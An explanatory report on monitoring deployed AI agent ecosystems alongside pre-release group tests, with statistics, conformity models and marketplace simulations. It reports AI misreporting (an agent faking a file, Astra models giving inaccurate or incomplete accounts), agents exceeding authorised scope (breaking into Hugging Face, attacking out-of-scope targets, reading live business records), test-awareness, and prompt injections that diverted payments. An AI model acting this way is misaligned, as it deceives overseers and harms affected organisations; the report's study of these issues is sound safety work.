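# Monitoring Deployed AI Agent Ecosystems as a Complement to Testing Agent Groups Before Release

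## Three sources of evidence on how groups of agents behave

Monitoring deployed AI agent ecosystems means collecting and analysing data on how AI agents behave together once people are using them. It complements testing before release, in which a developer tests a system and decides from the results whether to ship it. The roles of testing and monitoring used to be fairly distinct, because a program that passed its tests would mostly behave the same way afterwards. They are less distinct for agents, because many organisations now run agents on the same platforms, markets and code repositories, where the agents react to one another, and a test of any single agent doesn't include those reactions.

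### What an AI agent is, and how agents meet

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions (a search, a file edit, a payment) and feeds the results back to the model as new text. It may also halt the loop at set points until a person approves the next step. The loop lets an agent try another approach when one fails, whereas a language model without it answers a prompt and stops. Words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe an agent's outputs here and imply nothing about understanding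 or intent.

Two agents are connected if one can affect what the other does or knows. They may be connected by direct messages, by calls from one program to another, or by a folder that both read and write, even if nobody thought of the folder as a connection. An agent ecosystem is all the agents, from any number of owners, that act in a shared environment and can affect one another.

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations seldom link agents across business functions on purpose. Agents still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, use several companies' coding agents in parallel on the same code. Large retailers run automated pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. People's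 personal agents contact service desks that were built for human customers, and since January 2026 holders of some Australian bank cards have been able to let an agent complete a purchase.

Moltbook is a social network whose members are agents. According to *The volatility of agentic chatter* (Nair, 2026), it launched on 28 January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered agents four days later. Security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind those accounts, or nearly ninety agents per person, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many independent actors were there.

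### Group behaviour: a marketplace example

Group behaviour is a pattern that arises from interaction among agents and can't be found by examining any one of them. Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents shop for the same product from three sellers. Each agent's job is to buy from the cheapest seller, and in its developer's thorough tests it picked the lowest of three prices every time. The sellers start at 100, 101 and 102, and each seller's software adds 5 to the price whenever orders surge. In round one all 10,000 agents buy at 100, and that seller's price rises to 105. In round two they all move to the seller at 101, whose price rises to 106. After three rounds the prices are 105, 106 and 107, and after thirty they are 150, 151 and 152, even though every agent always bought at the lowest price on offer.

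The figures are only illustrative, but Reid and colleagues describe the mechanism behind them for markets such as insurance and energy retail. Many consumer agents act on the same price signal at the same time, and the seller's response becomes the next signal they all act on.

The result also depends on how much the sellers cut their prices. If the two sellers that lose the crowd of buyers each cut their price by 2.50 a round, prices return to 100, 101 and 102 every third round. If they cut by 5, prices trend downwards. The purchasing agents are identical in all three versions. To predict which price pattern will occur, their developer would need to test them with the sellers' pricing software, which belongs to other companies, and with enough buyers to cause a surge.

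### Three sources and four jobs

Evidence about such a population can come from a pre-release group test, from a staged rollout, or from monitoring after release.

A pre-release group test is an experiment in which several agents interact in a simulated or closed environment. Reid and colleagues advise testers to assemble all the agents as they will be configured in use and let them interact over many rounds, since group failures take time to appear and spread. They suggest starting with few agents and a narrow range of permitted actions, then adding more of both as confidence grows. They also recommend deliberately introducing faults, for example by corrupting an intermediate result or making a sub-agent unavailable, and measuring whether the group contains or amplifies them.

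In a staged rollout, the developer releases a system to a growing share of users or tasks and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or withdraw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends graduated rollout modelled on clinical trials. That recommendation concerns the effects of AI on users' mental health, and whether the method also works for agents that influence one another is a separate question.

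Monitoring covers whatever people learn from the system in use. It includes telemetry, the records a running system produces automatically (messages, tool calls, errors, costs), and traces, each of which links every step taken for one task across all the agents that worked on it. Outsiders also contribute studies of public platforms and incident reports. Watching agents one at a time is not enough. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* (October 2026), Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, listed coordination between several agents that is visible only at group level among the things current monitoring systems are likely to miss.

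Evidence on how groups of agents behave should help us predict a behaviour before it happens, detect it when it does, trace its cause, and stop it. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, as a small documented case shows. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that the list did not exist. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real.

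The problem was easy to detect, because people noticed it and repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist. It was also easy to trace, because the empty file and its author were visible. It was harder to stop, and the agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, before a person stepped in. It would probably also have been hard to predict, because the group already included models from different companies, a standard precaution against shared blind spots.

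Tracing can be much harder than that. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases. The record may have gaps, the record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or the harm may have no decisive step because it came from many individually reasonable actions. Better logs help with gaps and may help in finding a decisive step. They don't help in the marketplace above, where an investigator with a perfect record would find 10,000 agents making correct purchases. The problem there is that everyone reads one signal and sellers react to surges, so the remedy is to change that arrangement, for instance by adding a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade.

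The three sources are not equally suited to these jobs. A group test can predict behaviour without exposing the public, and it makes causes easy to trace because the tester can change one element and rerun the test. However, it only imitates the real population. Monitoring covers the real population, but it can detect a problem only after someone has been exposed. A staged rollout involves real users and can be stopped before it reaches everyone, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in large groups. For example, if prices surge only when thousands of agents move together, a release to a few dozen will not reveal the problem.

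### Who is in a position to monitor

Whether anyone can monitor the agents depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

An organisation that governs every agent in a system, such as a company running its own help-desk or coding agents, can monitor everything because it owns the logs and sets the permissions. It can also rebuild the whole system in a closed environment for a test. Its difficulty is that agents act faster than its reviewers can read. A company can also wrongly assume that it governs every agent. Once a customer sends a personal agent to the company's service desk, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern and may not even recognise as an agent.

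When several organisations share rules, as in a marketplace with terms of participation or a codebase with maintainers, each participant sees only its own agents and none sees the pattern across them. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap. Whoever runs the shared framework could see the pattern. In the price example, that is the marketplace operator, whose system handles every order. Looser arrangements, such as a standing agreement between trading partners, may have no such operator, in which case the agreement has to require participants to pool their records. Testing is limited in a similar way, because no participant can load a competitor's agents into its own sandbox. A faithful group test therefore requires a joint exercise, and a company testing alone has to guess how the other agents work.

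In ungoverned settings such as the open internet, nobody can monitor the whole system by default. No platform sits between the participants, so there is no central point of observation and no operator to maintain monitoring. Reid and colleagues mention partial substitutes, including voluntary data pooling and statistical detection from an incomplete view of the system, and describe all of them as early-stage.

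The view can be partial. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes a case from an advisory by CERT-In, India's national agency for cyber incidents. Models on research and evaluation runs had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records there. None of the affected organisations appears to have noticed. The companies that ran the models found out through internal reviews and told the agency, so detection depended on their diligence and honesty.

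An organisation's choice of where to deploy its agents determines their setting, regardless of what they can do. One agent can work in all three settings in an afternoon by editing an internal document, bidding in a marketplace and then fetching a tool from a public directory.

### Predict first, or watch

Some people hold that developers must predict how a group of agents will behave before exposing anyone to it. Their best argument is that once an agent has committed its owner to a deal with another organisation, or passed data to one, the owner cannot undo it alone. Reid and colleagues point out that the owner must then rely on cooperation, contract disputes or the courts, all of which are much slower than agents. If the harm is complete before monitoring detects it, monitoring can only record the loss. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026)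 accordingly makes testers responsible for showing that desirable emergent behaviours are reliable and undesirable ones unlikely. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) similarly demands that industry audit how agents succeed, and not only whether they do, before releasing them.

Others reply that group behavior cannot be predicted well enough. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, lists resource contention and failure propagation among the properties that emerge from local interactions in ways nobody can directly specify or control, and concludes that researchers must learn to detect the harmful ones and intervene. Reid and colleagues supply much of the reasoning. The number of possible states of a group grows combinatorially with the number of agents. Two runs from an identical start can end differently, so every test needs many repetitions,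 and a modest number of runs without failures still gives only limited assurance. The agents also adapt to one another, and the membership of the group changes after release. Release itself also changes the conditions. For example, a booking agent may pass its test against a handful of rivals and six months later be competing with dozens for scarce slots. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise calls post-deployment monitoring "a crucial practice" because AI systems can behave unpredictably.

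The failure of single-agent tests is weak evidence against group tests, though people sometimes use it to argue against them. Group tests should be judged on their own shortcomings. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that nobody can predict what a population will do by making each agent well behaved on its own, which seems right. The essay imagines a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with a catch, and the essay leaves open how many will turn back next time. But a group test could catch this problem. It could put a hundred agents in a simulated harbour, reward the catch, and run for fifty mornings to see whether the restraint survives.

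Few people defend either position in its pure form. The military paper also proposes monitoring, both during integration tests and after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, so the methods that advocates of monitoring would rely on more heavily are themselves unsettled. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the default, when evidence is thin, should be to delay release or to release and monitor.

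How much to rely on testing before release rather than monitoring should depend on the setting. The case for testing first is very strong for a military command system, because one organisation governs it and can assemble the whole group for a test, and because its mistakes may kill people. A marketplace operator who sees every order and can pause trading or reverse a sale risks much less by relying on monitoring. Group tests are weakest on the open internet, because nobody knows which agents will take part. People usually give this as the reason to rely on monitoring there, but no one has the job of monitoring the open internet or the data to do it.

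## Theory: what a limited test can rule out and how fast an alarm must come

Whether to delay a release or release with monitoring depends partly on how much risk remains after a test finds no problem and how far a problem spreads between the alarm and the response. Simple arithmetic can estimate both. The calculations here use round numbers for illustration, not measurements from a real agent ecosystem.

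### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer runs a group test 1,000 times and never sees a particular failure. Let p be the probability of the failure in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The developer can reject every value of p for which this probability is below 0.05, so the borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the borderline value is p ≈ 3/n.

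Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in more than 30 operations.

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit is 0.3% per run. If the released system does a million comparable runs a day, the test result is consistent with anything from zero to about 3,000 failures a day. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but a clean test of this size can't distinguish these cases.

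*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic when people combine several limits. Suppose a safeguard and its backup each pass 1,000 runs, so the rule puts the upper limit on each failure rate at 3 in 1,000. Multiplying the two limits gives a joint failure rate of 9 in a million, but if both true rates were at their limits, the chance of two clean tests would be 0.25%, not the 5% used to set each limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should also use what they know about an event beyond the clean record. That is good advice for a surgeon whose operation has a long history. Groups of agents have little history, and most of the missing evidence has to come from systems in use, so following this advice requires monitoring.

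### Why 50 agents make one observation

Agents in the same run influence one another, so 1,000 runs with 50 agents each do not provide 50,000 independent observations, which would cut the limit to 0.006%. If one agent posts a false claim and 49 others repeat it, the 50 errors have a single cause. A group failure such as a price spiral also either happens in a run or doesn't, so each run counts as one observation of that failure, however many agents take part.

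Larger groups therefore make each run more expensive without adding observations, but a developer may still need them because group size can change the result. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations in which random pairs of agents each chose one of two words and scored points when they matched. For one pair of words, a single agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 model preferred one word, while populations of six or more favoured the other, so a test with five agents would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups. Across four models and eleven word pairs, the size above which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

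### Counting mixtures

Real ecosystems also contain different kinds of agents. We can represent a mixture of 100 agents from 10 types as a line of agents sorted by type, with 9 dividers between the types. The line has 109 places, so there are about 4.3 trillion possible mixtures, one for each way of choosing 9 places for the dividers. At one mixture a second, testing them all would take about 135,000 years. The count leaves out which agents are connected to which and what instructions their owners gave them.

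The large number of mixtures is a smaller problem for testing than it looks. A poll of a thousand randomly chosen people can be informative about a country of any size. Likewise, a developer who drew 1,000 mixtures at random from those that will occur in use, and saw no failure, could apply the rule of three to all 4.3 trillion. But nobody knows which mixtures will occur, so nobody can draw that sample.

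Even a good sample would go out of date as developers update their agents and users find new tasks for them. Attackers are a worse problem because they don't pick mixtures at random. A failure that occurs in one mixture out of a billion is negligible under random sampling but quite likely if someone is looking for that mixture.

### Understanding the mechanism instead

A developer who understands how agents affect one another could predict group behaviour without testing every mixture, just as an engineer who knows how steel bends doesn't have to load a bridge with every possible combination of lorries.

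The best evidence for this comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They simulated populations in which every agent ran the same model and held one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one agent saw everyone else's current opinion and chose again. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone holds B) to +1 (everyone holds A). The probability that the agent chose A followed the same S-shaped curve for almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions:

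P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. A developer can estimate both from one agent by showing it various majorities. An ordinary test of a single agent would miss the effect, because it gives the agent no majority to follow.

Theory from the physics of magnets predicts that if β is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than a critical value, a population that starts on the side its agents disfavour can stay there. For β = 2, the critical value is about 0.27. An agent with h = 0.1 then chooses A about 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but less than 6% of the time when 90% of them hold B. A population of such agents that starts with 90% holding B moves to about 97% and stays there. If h is 0.3 instead, the population returns to A. De Marzo and colleagues ran simulations that began with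 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the predicted boundary correctly separated the populations that recovered from those that did not.

The prediction succeeded, but in a very simple setting where the agents were identical, had no memory, chose between two options and saw all the others. The word-matching simulations of Flint and colleagues also support the approach, since a theory of very large populations predicted the outcomes once groups were big enough, but they too used identical agents. Neither result covers a marketplace where agents from several developers see different parts of it.

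Extrapolating from small groups can also work for one model and fail for another. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested teams that succeeded only if every agent got its answer right. With one model, agents in teams of ten were each right 96% of the time. Ten independent agents with that accuracy would all be right about 66% of the time, close to the measured 68.9%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy per agent fell from 88.9% to 14.7% as the team grew from two to ten. Extrapolating from the accuracy of agents in pairs would have predicted that about 31% of ten-agent teams would succeed, but the real figure can't have exceeded 14.7%, the accuracy of a single agent in those teams.

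Developers can also try to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. They fitted a line to the ten highest estimates and extended it to a larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Developers can therefore learn more from a test with no failures than the rule of three gives them. The method assumes that the test questions resemble those asked after release and that attackers don't adapt. It also covers only single models. To adapt it to groups, developers would have to rerun each starting situation many times to estimate its probability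 of failure, and nobody has shown that the same pattern would hold.

Another weakness of relying on known mechanisms is that people tend not to notice which ones their list omits. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system. Some diagrams left out branches, and people were quite insensitive to what was missing. A developer with good models of conformity and price spirals may likewise feel well covered while missing other mechanisms. Monitoring is the more promising way to find a failure nobody thought to model.

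### What a delayed response costs

Monitoring has arithmetic of its own. Suppose an alarm sounds when a harmful behaviour has reached L agents, the number of affected agents doubles every T, and the response takes a time D to stop the spread. The number doubles D/T times during the response, so the harm reaches

H = L × 2^(D/T)

until the behaviour runs out of agents to affect. With L = 1,000, the result depends heavily on the doubling time:

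| Time from alarm to effective response | Agents affected if the number doubles every 30 minutes | Agents affected if the number doubles every 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 hours | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 hours | 256,000 | 16,000 |
| 8 hours | about 65 million | 256,000 |

In an ecosystem of 100,000 agents, the 30-minute version would reach nearly all of them within about four hours of the alarm, so a response after eight hours would protect none.

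Rearranging the formula gives the time available for a response as D = T × log₂(H/L). If an alarm sounds at 1,000 affected agents, the number doubles every 30 minutes and the operator can tolerate 10,000, the operator has about 100 minutes to read the alarm, decide what to do and act. Setting the alarm to sound at 500 agents adds only 30 minutes, and a more sensitive alarm usually brings more false alarms. Slowing the spread so that the number doubles every hour adds 100 minutes. An operator may therefore gain more from limiting how often agents can message one another than from improving its alarm.

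The formula assumes that each affected agent affects others at a steady rate, which is too pessimistic for some problems. A faulty web page, for example, might mislead 500 new agents an hour, however many it has already misled. If the alarm comes at 1,000 agents, the total eight hours later is 5,000. For other problems the formula is too optimistic. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one agent specification repeats in every copy made from it. If one event triggers the flaw in all the copies at once, there is no growth period in which to respond. Some behaviours spread only once a certain share of users has adopted the agents, so a lack of early spread doesn't show that T is long.

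### When monitoring can stand in for prediction

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause. By the time everyone could see the pollution, too much else depended on cars.

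Collingridge called that dependence entrenchment. Agents could become entrenched if, say, a retailer rebuilt its checkout, stock control and customer service around them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. A group test of agents before release can include few of those conditions, which leaves a similar early ignorance about their effects.

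Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He meant decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does little damage that they can quickly repair. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice implies that monitoring can replace prediction when the total unrecoverable loss is tolerable. If c is the unrecoverable loss per affected agent, the total is roughly c × L × 2^(D/T). It is most likely to be tolerable when the harm is visible, slow and reversible.

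Visibility matters because without an alarm the response never starts. The Indian organisations whose business records were read by models on research runs apparently never noticed, so L is undefined for them. Speed and reversibility can partly make up for each other. If each affected agent costs its owner 10 cents that nobody can recover, the loss in the 30-minute case is $1,600 when the response comes after two hours and about $6.5 million when it comes after eight. For a marketplace that can reverse its sales, c is close to zero, so even a fast failure may be acceptable. If each affected agent has published a patient's medical records, the 1,000 cases that exist when the alarm sounds are already too many, and only work done before release is useful.

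Stopping the cause doesn't always reverse the harm. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported one opinion to a population of 50 ordinary agents, and later removed them. On one pair of opinions, the ordinary agents kept the view that the added agents had pushed, although none of them remembered the episode. On another pair, the population returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had joined it. In the first case, an operator would have to push the population back, and D should include the time that takes.

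Croy's objection to Collingridge is that choosing correctable options requires prediction. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution, so nobody could have known which kind of car would be cheapest to correct. The objection applies here too, because L, T, D and c are all forecasts, but they are easier to forecast than the full list of things that might go wrong. A developer can measure D by rehearsing a shutdown. It can estimate T for known mechanisms from a group test, so testing is useful even when it can't rule a failure out. It can also lower c by restricting what its agents may do. For example, an agent that can't make payments won't lose money through one, even if it fails in an unforeseen way. Croy is right that such restrictions have drawbacks, and that deciding how much to restrict agents requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be.

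Correction also depends on having a fallback. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, warn against reducing Collingridge's advice to monitoring and correcting errors. He also advised keeping several options open, and preferred systems of many small units to a few large ones. A company that keeps a telephone line staffed by people can switch off its customer-service agents within minutes of an alarm. One that has closed the line will probably hesitate, and if the number of affected agents doubles every 30 minutes, a two-hour delay multiplies the harm by sixteen.

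## Controlled experiments: testing groups of agents before release

How well a group test predicts behaviour in real use, or quantities such as the doubling time, depends on what the developer includes in the test.

### Building a group test

The developer has to choose how many agents to test, which models they run on and what instructions each has. Researchers often run every agent on one model because the results are easier to interpret, though a real marketplace will contain several models. The environment determines which agents can reach one another and what they can do. It can be as simple as random pairs of agents naming letters, or as elaborate as a shop with search, messages and payments.

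The agents also need incentives, mostly given through a prompt that tells each one how it scores. If the prompt rewards each agent for matching its current partner and the whole group ends up agreeing, the agreement is group behaviour, whereas agreement among agents told to agree as a group shows only that they follow instructions.

A test also needs enough rounds for the behaviour to develop. In the price example, nothing looks wrong after the first round. One-round tests also underestimate privacy leaks. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models became much worse at withholding information as conversations grew longer.

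The outcome should describe the group, such as total spending or the share of agents that agree, and the developer needs something to compare it with. Another language model often scores free-text outcomes, but Reid and colleagues warn that it may make the same errors as the agents it grades. The developer then has to repeat the experiment many times, because even 40 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 7%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

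There is no standard method for testing groups of agents before release. Bengio and colleagues write that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agentic system's life cycle. Reid and colleagues add that even defining the system's boundaries is hard, because the agents and the links between them may change during use.

### What group tests have found

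In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether agents would develop a shared convention without being asked to. The agents played a game much like Flint and colleagues' word-matching game. At each step, software picked two of 24 agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw its last five encounters, but its prompt did not mention a wider population. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, and the researchers ran up to 40 populations for each of four models.

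Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, and populations of three of them did so within about 15 rounds. More surprisingly, when the only choices were Q and M, populations of Llama 3.1 agents tended to settle on M, even though a single agent with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is within the range of chance.

The bias came from the agents' histories. After one encounter, agents almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, which favours neither letter. After two failed encounters, they favoured M. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1%. Averaged over the likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time at their third encounter. Each extra M then made it more likely that the next partner had seen M succeed.

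A developer could in principle find this bias by testing one agent, if the test included the right histories. There are only 16 possible histories with two letters and two past encounters, but 10 billion with ten letters and five encounters. Running the group produces the histories that matter, so the developer doesn't have to guess them.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) for a Llama 3 model to 67% for a Llama 2 model, and it also depended on which letter was established. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker letter switched with no added agents.

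With these results, a developer could predict which letter a population would probably adopt and how easily an attacker could change it, as long as all members run the same model and meet at random. Ashery and colleagues leave realistic social networks and mixtures of models to future work.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that is closer to a real product. In the larger version, 100 agents shop for customers and 300 sell for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. All the customers and businesses are synthetic. A customer's agent can search, send messages and pay, and a business's agent can answer questions and propose an order.

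The researchers score each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, but it falls to zero if any item or amenity is missing. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Paying $10 at such a restaurant scores 22 − 10 = 12, while paying $9 at one without live music scores 0 − 9 = −9. The researchers add up all customers' scores and compare the total with the best possible one, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements.

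Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum when the search returned the three best matches. Agents did worse with ordinary keyword search, and worse still when it returned longer lists. Lengthening the list from three results to 100 cut the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer.

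The agents favoured early offers. Every model accepted the first proposal it received in 60% to 100% of cases and the third rarely or never. This bias was weakest in the test where GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

An operator that ran this test before opening a marketplace would learn that businesses could win orders by replying faster, without improving what they sell. It could then try a remedy in the same simulation, such as holding proposals until several have arrived. It would not learn how soon businesses would start competing on speed, because the simulated businesses did not adapt to past results.

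OpenAI has started to test for unintended contact between agents, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI describes giving an agent a browsing task in an environment that also contains a message board. Messages on the board urge the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both almost always found the board. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% of runs and never followed them.

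No other agent takes part in this test, because OpenAI wrote the messages in advance. The result can still help predict how a group would behave. The reproduction number is the average number of other agents that one affected agent passes a behaviour to. If every agent that followed the instructions also reposted them where three new agents would read them, Sol's 52% compliance rate would give a reproduction number of about 1.6, and the instructions would spread. If only one new agent read each repost, the number would be 0.52 and the instructions would die out. The test measures how often an exposed agent complies, but how many agents each one reaches depends on the ecosystem.

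In internal testing, OpenAI noticed agents in Codex, its coding tool, communicating with other agents of the same user. It also acknowledges that none of the measurements in the system card covers this communication.

### What a test can do that monitoring can't

To test whether agents favour businesses at the top of a search list, Bansal and colleagues created three identical businesses and varied only their position. The stronger models chose almost evenly among them, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time. An operator watching live sales would struggle to isolate the effect of position, because businesses near the top of a real list are usually there for reasons that could also affect sales.

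Researchers can also create conditions that nobody should create on a live platform. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake awards, fake reviews, and descriptions containing text disguised as a system instruction. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business, but they had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers can also rerun a controlled experiment. A live population settles on a convention once, so an observer who sees it adopt M can't tell whether that outcome was inevitable or due to chance. Ashery and colleagues could estimate this because they ran many populations from the same starting point.

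Most importantly, testing can stop a release before the public uses the model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company's own tests found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, including by giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. A test that measured only task success might have counted it as an improvement.

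The reported failures concerned how one agent treats its user, so the case is better evidence for testing in general than for testing groups of agents. No one can confirm that the tests were right, either, because an unreleased model has no record of public use to compare the results with.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, which rates the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI therefore seems to use these tests to judge how much of a problem is acceptable, without treating any one result as a fixed limit. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems,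 told reporters that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

### Missing counterparts

Even thorough tests of single agents miss effects that appear only when agents interact. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that delegation between agents speeds up activity, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. *Position* argues that evaluators should test an agent in its environment instead of testing the model alone. That is an improvement, but an environment built for one agent usually has stand-ins for the other participants.

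*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation that screens customer-service agents before they deal with real customers. A batch of 100 simulated interactions took under ten minutes, and the screen caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But any tool that could change something returned an invented response in the right format. A refund tool, for instance, would report a refund without making one. The test therefore could not reveal delays, lasting changes or side effects.

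Group behaviour often depends on those changes. In the price example, if a stand-in replaced the sellers' software and always returned the prices 100, 101 and 102, the test would not show the price spiral.

Even if a developer had perfect copies of today's agents, it could not test against agents that have not been released yet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a company that had tested its own agents alongside the older model would soon have been dealing with a different one. The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention varied widely between Llama models, which suggests that this kind of change could matter a great deal. An agent can also change without a new version. The military paper notes that an agent that keeps a memory is not the same test subject from one week to the next.

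Testers can partly make up for this by including counterparts more hostile than they expect. An agent that still spends its owner's money well when every business lies to it will probably cope with a market where a few do. But the price spiral involves no dishonest counterparts, so these tests would not reveal it.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently because the situation looks like a test. Researchers look in a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, for signs that it thinks it is being tested. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In another passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

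A model that recognizes a test may behave better, as when its chain of thought mentions a grader, or more carelessly, as when it treats the environment as a toy. The UK's AI Security Institute faced this uncertainty when it tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises, described in OpenAI's system card. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its chain of thought often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

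The institute notes that the result would be much weaker evidence about real use if Astra attacked only after correctly concluding that the targets were fake. But a model can also reach that conclusion wrongly. In earlier incidents, models from other developers described real parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their scope.

Groups probably make this problem worse. If each agent in a group of five independently had a 41.1% chance of showing signs of awareness of being tested, at least one would do so in 93% of runs, and that agent could then message the others. Each simulated counterpart also gives an agent more chances to notice something artificial.

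### Replaying real records

Developers have tried to make tests more realistic by building them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take past conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off at some point and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often such replies will occur after release, and the developer can later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

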